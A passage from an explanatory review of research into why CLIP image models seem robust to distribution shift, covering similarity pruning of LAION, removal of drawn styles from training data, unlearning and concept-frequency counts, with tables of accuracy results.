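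Prompts and the contrastive loss also explained little of CLIP's effective robustness. Testing over a hundred combinations of templates and class names changed CLIP's accuracy a lot, but raised effective robustness no more than mixing the model's predictions with random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. This left the training images as the remaining explanation, and Fang and colleagues conclude that captions matter mainly because they let developers collect varied images without labelling them.

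In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on data from six different sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same line relating ImageNetV2 accuracy to ImageNet accuracy.

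Models trained on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. The same was true when the mixture included all 30 million pairs. If variety were enough to produce robustness, the mixture should have done at least as well as the better source.

A simplified mathematical model by Nguyen and colleagues suggests why. There are two classes, and a linear classifier separates them along a direction θ that it learns from the training data. Each test set k has its own ideal direction θₖ and a signal strength ρₖ. With enough data and dimensions, accuracy on test k is

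acc(k) = Φ( c × ρₖ × cos(θₖ, θ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c depends on the amount and noisiness of the training data and on the training method. Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies on a standard test 1 and a shifted test 2 and taking their ratio gives

slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)

Because c cancels out, adding more data of the same kind moves a model along its line, and only a different kind of data changes the slope. Suppose the signal strengths are equal and the training data has a cosine of 0.8 with the standard test. If its cosine with the shifted test is 0.4, the slope is 0.5, and a model that scores 84% on the standard test scores 69% on the shifted one. If that cosine is 0.6, the slope is 0.75 and the same model scores 77%. Nguyen and colleagues built this dependence on similarity to the test into their theoretical model, so the result can't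 establish that similarity also explains CLIP's robustness.

### How the reference test changes the answer

All these comparisons use ImageNet as the reference test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this favours models trained on other data. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was held-out YFCC images.

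A model tends to do especially well on a reference test that matches its training data, so its lower scores on other tests make it look fragile. A model trained on different data has no such advantage on the reference test, so it looks robust.

Shi and colleagues therefore use two reference tests, one for each kind of training data. Instead of fitting a line, they fit a plane:

logit(predicted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(acc₁) + w₂ × logit(acc₂) + b

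Here acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, logit(a) is ln(a/(1−a)), and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted by regression over many models. Effective robustness is still actual minus predicted accuracy. The reference test for LAION consists of held-out images whose captions matched ImageNet class names.

The table gives effective robustness in percentage points. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, and its models were not used to fit the plane.

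| Models and shifted test | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on 15 million LAION pairs, average of four tests | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| The same models, ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, ImageNet-R | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, ImageNet-Sketch | +38.92 | −1.31 |

Nearly all of the apparent robustness on sketches disappears. The models are as accurate on sketches as before, but that accuracy is about what one would predict from their accuracy on ImageNet and on held-out LAION images. Because LAION contains sketches, the held-out images may include some too, and accuracy on them would then partly measure the same skill as the sketch test.

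The method works only when researchers know what every model trained on, so it can't be used on OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two reference tests are much closer to each other than to the shifted test.

### Nearest-neighbour similarity

None of this work identified which property of the data makes CLIP robust. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the least impressive explanation, that LAION contains images very similar to the test images. They measured the perceptual similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their embeddings from a CLIP ViT-B/16+ model. This measure reflects both content and style.

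They used two quantities. For a test image t, the nearest-neighbour similarity is its similarity to the closest training image:

s_test(t) = the largest s(t, x) over all training images x

For a training image x, it is the similarity to the closest test image:

s_train(x) = the largest s(t, x) over all test images t

The first shows how well the training data covers a test image, and the second helps decide which training images to remove. According to the preprint by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the most common value of s_test for ImageNet-Sketch is about 0.65 when the training data is ImageNet and about 0.8 when it is LAION-400M.

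CLIP's accuracy on sketches rises with this similarity, but the researchers had to change the training data to find out whether the similarity causes the higher accuracy.

Retraining even a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, took several days on eight A100 GPUs. To make repeated runs practical, the researchers first removed duplicates and very similar images within LAION-400M, without using any test set to choose them. This left 199.8 million pairs, which they call LAION-200M. A model trained on LAION-200M scored 62.1% on ImageNet and 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, both less than one percentage point below a model trained on LAION-400M.

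### Removing tens of millions of images

The first experiment removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M in three ways. Near-pruning starts with the images most similar to the test set, those with the highest s_train. Far-pruning starts with the least similar images, and random pruning ignores similarity. The researchers did the near- and far-pruning once for ImageNet-Sketch and once for ImageNet photographs, which made 15 training sets.

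Removing the training images most similar to the test images (near-pruning) reduced accuracy much faster than removing images at random. Removing the least similar images (far-pruning) did little harm until fewer than 100 million images remained, and at some training set sizes accuracy was slightly higher than with the full set.

Near-pruning may lower accuracy on ImageNet's tests because the model needs images like those in the tests, or because it removes clear pictures with good captions, which would help with any task. To tell which, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the same models on MNIST's handwritten digits and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In several cases the pattern reversed, with near-pruning raising accuracy and far-pruning lowering it, so the images near ImageNet's tests aren't just better training data for every task.

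Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used far-pruning to build a core set of 100 million images, chosen for their similarity to six ImageNet tests: the standard validation set and the five shifted ones. A model trained on this set averaged 50.7% on the six tests, the same as a model trained on all of LAION-200M. A model trained on a set of equal size, made by removing duplicates more aggressively, averaged 43.7%. The core set is useful for studying what drives these scores, but because the researchers used the test images to select it, the result doesn't show that the other half of LAION-200M is useless for other tasks. They don't recommend the core set as a replacement for general methods of reducing a dataset.

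Near-pruning removes too many images to show whether a model's accuracy comes from generalisation or from overlap with the training data. The 50 million images removed include far more than close lookalikes, and pruning the images most similar to one ImageNet test set also lowered accuracy on the others.

### Matching ImageNet's distance from the test

The main experiment removes only the images that give LAION an advantage over ImageNet. For a sketch of a beagle, the nearest image in ImageNet's training set is probably a photograph of a beagle. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call any LAION image closer to the sketch than that image "highly similar".

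They define the similarity gap between a training set and a test set as the list of s_test values, one for each test image. Despite the name, higher values mean that the two sets are closer. The aim is to prune LAION until its similarity gap is the same as ImageNet's:

1. Add ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions of the form "a photo of a {object class}".
2. For each test image, find its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image. This is the test image's limit.
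3. Mark every LAION image whose similarity to that test image is above the limit.
4. After going through all the test images, delete every marked image along with its caption.
5. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining pairs.

Suppose the test has only two images, a sketch of a beagle with a limit of 0.65 and a sketch of a teapot with a limit of 0.72. The similarities below are invented.

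| LAION image | Similarity to beagle sketch | Similarity to teapot sketch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pencil sketch of another beagle | 0.85 | 0.35 | remove |
| cartoon of a foxhound | 0.68 | 0.30 | remove |
| line drawing of a kettle | 0.33 | 0.70 | keep |
| photograph of a beagle | 0.61 | 0.28 | keep |

Each test image has its own limit, so the kettle stays even though it is closer to the teapot sketch than the foxhound is to the beagle sketch. After pruning, the closest training image to the beagle sketch is the ImageNet photograph, with a similarity of 0.65. The first step adds ImageNet because otherwise the closest remaining image would be the LAION photograph at 0.61, and the pruned data would be slightly further from the sketch than ImageNet is.

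### Accuracy after retraining

The starting set had about 201 million pairs. Pruning it against ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million of them, or about 4%, and pruning against ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million. Pruning against the other four tests removed far fewer, between 139,000 and 377,000 each, as one would expect if LAION's advantage is mainly in drawings and other renditions.

| Training data | Pairs removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
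|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 43.99% |
| pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 44.12% |
| pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 45.08% |
| pruned against all six tests | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 44.39% |

Removing the highly similar images lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R. For each of the other four tests, removing the training images highly similar to that test's images changed its accuracy by less than half a point. Changes of about a point are hard to interpret, since accuracy on ObjectNet varied by 1.6 points across the eight models with no clear pattern. The drops on the two rendition tests are well outside that range.

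Leaving ImageNet out of the training data lowered accuracy only slightly, from 48.6% to 43.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.6% to 68.3% on ImageNet-R.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compare the pruned model with the trend line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-Sketch accuracy for models trained on ImageNet. The pruned model scores 68.34% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but it scores 44.78%. CLIP's advantage over the line was about 36 points before pruning and 31 after it, so highly similar images account for roughly 15% of the advantage. They conclude that high similarity can't be the main explanation, and that the scale and diversity of the data help CLIP learn features that generalise better.

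The 14% figure comes from a line that uses ImageNet as its only reference. Shi and colleagues found that adding a LAION reference removed an advantage of about 39 points on the same test, for models they hadn't used in the fit. They didn't evaluate the pruned models, so the two-reference method's prediction for those models is unknown. The 5.4-point drop is the more solid finding because it doesn't depend on a reference line. The remaining 31 points show how differently models trained on LAION and on ImageNet handle sketches, and could still come from the sketches left in the training data.

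### Why a strong correlation can go with a small drop

Accuracy rises from 35% for the least familiar sketches (similarity 0.38) to 69% for the most familiar (similarity about 1), yet removing the most similar training images lowers it by only 5.4 points. A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Accuracy rises by an average of about 5.5 points for every 0.1 of similarity, and pruning lowers the similarity of a typical sketch from about 0.8 to about 0.65. If the relationship were linear and entirely causal, accuracy would fall by about 8 points.

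The actual drop is about two-thirds of the estimated drop. The remaining third could be because sketches with many lookalikes tend to be easier, but the estimate is too crude to be confident of this. It uses the most common similarities rather than the full distribution, and takes the correlation from a model trained on a larger version of LAION.

The correlation between similarity and accuracy describes differences between sketches, but most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models is present across all sketches. Even on the sketches least similar to its training images, with a similarity of 0.38, CLIP's accuracy is 35%, well above the 14% that the ImageNet line predicts for sketches in general. Removing similar training images can't eliminate this advantage, because CLIP also has it on sketches that had hardly any similar training images.

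This also fits with the large effect of near-pruning. If a model learns about sketched beagles from thousands of loosely similar pictures, removing the closest few has a limited effect, but removing 50 million images may eliminate most of those pictures.

### What the pruning left in place

The similarity scores come from a CLIP model, and an image that CLIP scores as dissimilar might be a close match by another measure. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they removed every highly similar image, but they cite studies in which CLIP similarity agreed well with human judgements. They also calculated the similarities between the test sets and ImageNet's training images with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.80 for ObjectNet to 0.93 for ImageNet's validation set, and the correlation for ImageNet-Sketch was 0.87.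 But both encoders are CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, so they may miss the same similarities. Repeating the pruning with an encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, would be a stronger check.

A more serious limitation is that the rule matches only the closest training image. For a sketch with a limit of 0.65, ImageNet may have one photograph at 0.65 and nothing else above 0.55, while the pruned LAION data has hundreds of drawings at 0.64. The similarity gap is the same for both, even though the LAION model has far more relevant material to learn from.

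A count by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggests this happened on a large scale. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.86 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of that sketch's limit. ImageNet had 131,087, about 68 times fewer. They expect these images just below the limit to have a large influence on CLIP's performance. Their result is therefore compatible with a weaker version of the similarity hypothesis, in which CLIP does well because it has seen many fairly similar images rather than a few very similar ones.

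The rule also ignores captions, so it treats a drawing the same way whether or not the caption names the class.

All the retrained CLIP models were the same size, ViT-B/32. *Never Seen Before* found that larger CLIP models gained more from training on a benchmark's images, so a larger model might lose more from the pruning.

The retraining was also limited to ImageNet's classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same correlation between similarity and accuracy on photographs of celebrities and on pictures of birds against different backgrounds, but they didn't retrain models for those tests. They avoided wildlife-camera and satellite images because this CLIP model scored only 7% and 13% on them, which leaves little accuracy to explain.

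No other group appears to have repeated the pruning experiment. Later researchers have mostly accepted its conclusion and looked for other explanations. The review of earlier work in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes high similarity as a factor once believed to be key, and cites studies in which the distribution of classes in the training data mattered more and richer captions improved robustness. Those studies changed other properties of the data, so they don't test whether the pruning removed enough images.

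The pruning left other sketches in the training data. A sketch of a cat, for example, is usually not similar enough to a sketch of a dog to exceed the dog sketch's similarity limit. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they didn't measure performance on an unseen style. That would have required identifying every sketch in LAION, and they weren't sure how to classify difficult cases such as tattoos and small sketches on objects in ordinary photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) later built a classifier for this purpose in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They estimated that renditions made up about 12% of the data left after pruning against all six tests, compared with 14% of LAION-200M.

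## Removing a whole visual style from the training data

The renditions that similarity pruning left in LAION are an example of domain contamination, which occurs when the training data contains images from a domain that the test was meant to hold out, even if none of them closely resembles a test image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al.) measured its effect by removing renditions of every kind from the training data and retraining CLIP.

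### Sorting 200 million images by style

The researchers started from LAION-200M, the reduced version of LAION-400M that they had used for pruning. One of them labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour. The labelling rules depend mostly on whether objects have the texture, or surface detail, of a photograph.

| Label | Examples |
|---|---|
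| natural | photographs, including blurry, grainy or retouched ones that keep their texture; photographs with a watermark |
| rendition | drawings and paintings; stylised book covers; photographs so altered that much of the texture is gone |
| ambiguous | a tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back; a sculpture with real objects around it; a photograph of an object with a distinct drawing on it |

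To check the labels, two more of the researchers relabelled 3,000 of the images. The majority vote matched the original label for 93%.

The researchers then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and compared their precision and recall. For natural images, precision is the share of images classified as natural that are natural, and recall is the share of all natural images that the classifier finds. Precision matters more here because a drawing misclassified as a photograph ends up in a training set that should contain no drawings, while a missed photograph is only lost data. The researchers therefore tuned each classifier to 98% precision on a validation set and, for each domain, chose the one with the highest recall.

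For natural images, they chose a fine-tuned CLIP model that picks one of the three labels. For renditions, they chose a CLIP-based classifier that separates renditions from everything else. On another 3,000 images, the natural-image classifier had 95% precision and found 44% of the natural images. The rendition classifier had 98% precision and found 41% of the renditions.

Finally, they ran both classifiers on LAION-200M and counted an image as ambiguous if the two disagreed about it.

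| Thresholds | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | 60.7% | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| 98% precision | 28.4% | 63.7% | 7.9% |

The strict thresholds produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. They also discarded 127 million images, about half of which would count as natural at the default thresholds.

The test sets needed cleaning too. Besides the ImageNet family, the researchers used DomainNet, which has 345 object classes in six domains: photographs, paintings, clipart, infographics, sketches and very simple line drawings. They labelled 1,000 images from each domain by hand and found that 111 of the supposed photographs were renditions and 101 of the supposed paintings were natural images. Cleaning with the strict thresholds kept 34,564 images from ImageNet-Sketch and 15,847 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R.

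### Accuracy with and without renditions

In the main comparison, every training set has 57 million images, so differences in accuracy can't come from the amount of data. One CLIP model (a ViT-B/32, as in the pruning experiment) was trained on LAION-Natural and another on a random sample of LAION-200M. Two more were trained on mixtures in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. The table shows average accuracy on five natural and seven rendition test sets, after cleaning.

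| Training data | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| mixture with 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| mixture with 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The researchers summarise the effect as the relative corrected OOD accuracy:

relative corrected OOD accuracy = (accuracy after training on natural images only) / (accuracy after training on an equally large random sample)

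Using the averages in the table, this ratio is 0.45 (17.81/39.58) for renditions and 1.07 (39.72/36.99) for natural images. Without renditions in its training data, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images.

Unlike LAION-Natural, the random sample also contains ambiguous images, which might account for some of the gap. In the mixtures, which have no ambiguous images, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on the rendition tests by 23 points and lowered it on the natural tests by less than one point, so clear renditions are enough to produce the effect.

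Another possible explanation is that the renditions show more of the objects in the tests, since the researchers didn't match the subjects of the two collections. But the natural and rendition tests share most of their classes, so extra examples of those objects should also have improved accuracy on photographs, which instead fell slightly.

On the original, uncleaned test sets, the ratio for renditions is higher, at 21.98/40.66, or 0.54, partly because the rendition sets include some photographs, which a model trained on photographs can recognise. But the strict thresholds also select the renditions that look least like photographs, which are probably the hardest for such a model. The loss on a typical drawing may therefore be somewhat smaller than on the cleaned tests.

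An accuracy of 17.8% is also far better than guessing, which would give 0.5% or less on any of the rendition tests. CLIP evidently learns something from photographs that helps it recognise drawings. The abstract's claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is too strong for this result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues are more accurate on their project page, where they say that having renditions in the training data significantly influences CLIP's performance on renditions.

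The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, and the ratio stayed about the same. More data improves both models by roughly the same factor, so the gap between them widens in percentage points. At a ratio of 0.45, for example, if the model trained on random data improves from 20% to 40%, the natural-only model improves from 9% to 18%, and the gap grows from 11 points to 22. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' earlier finding that effective robustness depends on the kind of training data and hardly on the amount.

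Effective robustness shows the same split between domains. Models trained on LAION-Natural are as robust as models trained on LAION-200M on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but much less robust on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where they are closer to models trained on ImageNet.

At the default thresholds, about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions. To see whether these matter, the researchers trained some ResNet-50 models on about a million natural images from ImageNet and others on random ImageNet samples of the same size. The two groups did not differ significantly on any test.

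### Why similarity pruning had so little effect

CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when retrained after similarity pruning, but lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when retrained without the whole style. Much of the difference arises because similarity pruning left most of the clear renditions in the data. Even at the domain classifiers' strict thresholds, renditions made up 6.4% of the data left after pruning against all six tests, or about 12 million images. LAION-200M had 15.7 million by the same standard, so pruning had removed only about a quarter of them.

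| | Similarity pruning | Style removal |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 12.4 million images closest to the tests | all images except clearly natural ones |
| Clear renditions left | about 12 million | almost none |
| Accuracy kept | 88% on ImageNet-Sketch, 93% on ImageNet-R | 45% on average over seven rendition tests |

Twelve million renditions is a lot, given that 13 million in the mixtures were enough to match the accuracy of a model trained on random LAION images. The pruned set also had three times as many images in total, and training on photographs slightly improves accuracy on renditions.

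The pruning experiment suggests that CLIP can do well on sketches without the training images most similar to them, while the style experiment suggests that it needs renditions of some kind to do well on renditions. Both can be true if CLIP learns mainly from the many drawings that only loosely resemble the test images.

From the pruning result, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better. But LAION-Natural is also varied and has over 40 times as many images as ImageNet, yet models trained on it do poorly on renditions. The diversity that matters for these tests therefore must include renditions, so "generalisation" is a misleading name for much of the performance that remained after pruning. The later paper says that it directly challenges the earlier one, which is fair for this conclusion.

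Neither experiment tests compositional generalisation, because similarity pruning left sketches of both dogs and other things in the data, and LAION-Natural has almost no sketches.

### How many renditions to include

For anyone building a training set, the practical question is how many renditions to put in it. The researchers varied the proportion while keeping the total size fixed, then plotted each model's accuracy on natural tests against its accuracy on rendition tests. They counted the point furthest from the origin as the best, which amounts to maximising

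√(natural accuracy² + rendition accuracy²)

LAION-Natural scores 43.5 by this measure, based on the accuracies in the table above, and the mixture with 16 million renditions scores 57.1. The formula gives both domains equal weight, so someone who cares mainly about photographs would want fewer renditions than the highest-scoring mixture contains.

The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the figure's caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. The figure labels the best mixtures 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1, which fits either range depending on which domain comes first. An equal mixture is within both ranges. In both, renditions make up at least 25% of the images, well above the 8–14% in LAION-200M. With only 16 million renditions available, the researchers couldn't test an equal mixture of more than about 32 million images.

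In another experiment, they kept the set of natural images fixed and added more and more renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. Natural images therefore help a model with renditions, but much less efficiently than renditions do. A small number of renditions improved accuracy on these tests more than a much larger number of extra natural images. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, with quickly diminishing returns.

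### Imperfect filters, ambiguous images and larger models

Both domain classifiers are based on CLIP, so they may make the same mistakes it does. The researchers measured precision against human labels, which gives some protection. Still, at 98% precision, about a million images in LAION-Natural aren't clearly natural. Any renditions among them would help the natural-only model, so the true effect of removing the style may be slightly larger than measured.

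The ambiguous images are a bigger gap in the evidence, because they make up almost two-thirds of LAION-200M at the strict thresholds and no experiment measured their effect separately. The model trained on a random sample of 57 million images saw only about 4.5 to 8 million renditions, yet it did almost as well on renditions as the model trained on a mixture with 13 million. The ambiguous images may have compensated for the smaller number of renditions, or the extra renditions may have added little. The researchers expect images with both natural and drawn elements to help considerably.

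The largest training sets in the experiment are about a seventh the size of OpenAI's. The ratio is stable from 4 to 57 million images, which is decent evidence that the gap would persist at 400 million, but it can't stay constant forever. Once a model trained on everything approaches 100% on renditions, a natural-only model that keeps improving will start to catch up. The researchers trained only one size of CLIP model. They argue from earlier work that architecture has little influence on effective robustness, so a different result for larger models is less likely but still possible.

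They also tested only one division, between photographs and renditions. LAION-Natural excludes every drawn or painted style, which is a harder test than excluding one style and keeping several others. In a smaller experiment, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reports 19.5% accuracy on sketches after training on photographs alone and 30.1% after adding other styles but no sketches.

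Domain contamination may also affect tests of how models handle damaged images. ImageNet-C, an older test, adds artificial damage such as blur and compression to ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that web images already have many of these defects, so high scores no longer show that a model can handle unfamiliar damage. They designed six new kinds of distortion that should be rare even in LAION. Their test does not require retraining a model, but it depends on the distortions staying rare in future training data.

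### Unlearning as a cheaper test

The style experiments used about 28 CLIP models and 8,000 A100 GPU hours. Unlearning is an alternative that needs less computing. It modifies a trained model to remove the effect of some of its training data.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget the domains in DomainNet. They attached a small classifier to the image encoder and trained it to tell DomainNet images from random noise, while training the encoder to prevent the classifier from telling them apart. At the same time, they continued ordinary CLIP training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve the model's general abilities. A control model received only the ordinary CLIP training.

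| Test | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clipart | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

The unlearning seems to have removed knowledge of DomainNet's images more than of their styles, perhaps because the procedure treated DomainNet's photographs and drawings alike. Son and colleagues take the drop on DomainNet as evidence that the unlearning worked, but a model that could no longer recognise sketches should also do much worse on ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy fell by less than a point compared with the control. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by more. The procedure is a weak substitute for retraining on LAION-Natural.

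Unlearning may work better for classes than for styles. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, for a CLIP model trained from scratch on ImageNet, unlearning a set of classes had a similar effect to training without them, at least when the researchers then compared methods for learning from a few labelled examples. But ImageNet is hundreds of times smaller than CLIP's pretraining data, and its classes have clear labels, so the result may not carry over to styles in web data.

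### Present in the data, but poorly learned

Even when the training data includes a style, the model may not have learned it well. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models fine-tuned on some domains of a benchmark and tested on another. A test image's similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, the cosine similarity between a test image and the text of its correct label before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy better.

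They first discarded images with very low alignment, which often had wrong labels, and images with very high alignment, which often had the label written in the picture. They then split the remaining images from five benchmarks at an alignment of 0.21. The best single training method scored 84.7% on the well-aligned images and 57.1% on the poorly aligned ones. Without further training, CLIP scored 79.0% and 48.1%.

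CLIP chooses the label with the highest cosine similarity, so alignment is close to a measure of whether CLIP already gets the answer right. It's unsurprising, then, that alignment predicts accuracy better than similarity to a training image does, and it can't explain why some images are well aligned. The more informative result is that further training on other domains helped so little with images that were poorly aligned at the start. Across all the methods that Teterwak and colleagues tested, including combinations, the best average on those images was 57.2%, against 75.8% for a model trained on the test domain itself.

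## Counting how often test concepts appear in the training data

A training set may contain no copy of a test image or anything closely resembling it, but still contain thousands of captioned pictures of the same kind of object. The number of these image-caption pairs is the object's concept frequency. If accuracy depends strongly on concept frequency, a high zero-shot score mainly reflects how often the model saw the test's class names in training. To measure this dependence, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in public training sets.

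### How to count a concept

The concepts come from 27 downstream tasks: 17 classification tests, two tests of matching images with captions, and eight sets of prompts for image generators. For classification tests, each class name is a concept, including actions such as brushing teeth. For the other tasks, the concepts are the nouns in the captions or prompts, such as "man" and "hat" in "A man is wearing a hat". Udandarao and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than five test items, then counted the rest as follows:

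1. Reduce the words in every training caption to their dictionary forms, so that "beagles" becomes "beagle", and build an index that lists the captions containing each word.
2. Look up the concept in the index. If its name has several words, look up each one separately and keep the captions that contain all of them.
3. Run every training image through RAM++, a network that estimates which items on a list appear in a picture. The list has all 4,029 concepts, with a short description of each written by GPT-4. Tag the image with every concept whose probability exceeds 0.7.
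4. Count a pair only if both its caption and its image match the concept.

The invented pairs below show what this would count as a beagle.

| Image | Caption | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| beagle on a beach | "our beagle at the beach" | yes |
| beagle on a sofa | "Sunday afternoon" | no, the caption lacks the name |
| sailing ship | "HMS Beagle" | no, the image has no beagle |
| beagle in a garden | "tricolour hound puppy" | no, the caption uses other words |

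Requiring both matches is sensible because web captions often don't describe their images. The caption and the image had no concept in common in 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M and 5% of those in LAION-400M. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each set by hand, they judged 40.5% of the YFCC-15M pairs and 7% of the LAION-400M pairs to be mismatched.

A search of four training sets for CLIP models, with between 3 million and 400 million image-text pairs, found that in each set a few test concepts were very common and more than two-thirds were extremely rare relative to the size of the set. The same concepts tended to be rare in all four sets, with correlations between the sets' counts ranging from 0.63 to 0.97.

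### A fixed gain for every tenfold increase

Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching pairs, and a and b are constants for a given model. Each tenfold increase in n adds b percentage points. The table shows average classification accuracy for models with the same ViT-B/16 image encoder.

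| Training set | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

For LAION-400M, accuracy rises by 18.6 points from the 1–10 column to the last one, which is three tenfold steps, so b is about 6. Suppose a concept has 5,000 pairs and an accuracy of 70%. If the line continued, 76% would take 50,000 pairs, 82% would take 500,000, and 94% would take 50 million, an eighth of the whole of LAION-400M. Rearranging the formula gives the increase in data needed for any gain:

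n₂ / n₁ = 10^((accuracy₂ − accuracy₁) / b)

With b = 6, one more point of accuracy takes about 47% more pairs, and ten more points take about 46 times as many. The "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this growth. The line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The formula predicts the same improvement in performance when a concept goes from 5 pairs to 50 as when it goes from 5 million to 50 million. Someone could collect the 45 extra pictures of an unusual bird in an afternoon. If the relationship is causal, adding a few examples of the rarest concepts is much more efficient than enlarging the whole crawl.

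The trend appeared with five image encoders and three prompt styles, in both classification and matching images with captions. It also held when Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts from captions alone or images alone, and for two CLIP variants with modified training objectives. They found similar trends for 24 image generators, although human ratings of the generated pictures were less consistent.

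### Controls for similar images and for web data

Common concepts probably have more training images that resemble the test images, so similarity could explain why accuracy rises with concept frequency. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used near-pruning to remove the 50 million images most similar to the test images from LAION-200M, then trained a ViT-B/32 on the rest. Accuracy was considerably lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

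The control is narrower than the paper's main text suggests. According to the appendix, the pruning was based only on similarity to ImageNet's validation images. The training data may therefore still contain many images resembling those in the other 16 classification tests, which cover subjects including birds, flowers and aircraft.

A second control used SynthCI-30M, a training set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. A model trained on it showed the same trend, which makes it less likely that a quirk of web crawls is the cause. However, image generators also learn from web data, and the paper includes examples of them drawing rare concepts wrongly. A synthetic set may therefore have both fewer and worse pictures of concepts that are rare on the web.

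### Let It Wag!, a test of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues used their counts to build a classification test from 290 of the least frequent concepts. They called it Let It Wag!, after the long tail of the frequency distribution. It has about 130,000 images from Flickr and two search engines, spread evenly over the classes. The researchers kept only images dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with existing training sets. They then removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand.

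They tested 40 CLIP models on it. The table shows a selection.

| Image encoder | Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CC-12M | 37.4% | 11.5% | 25.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 63.3% | 33.5% | 29.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
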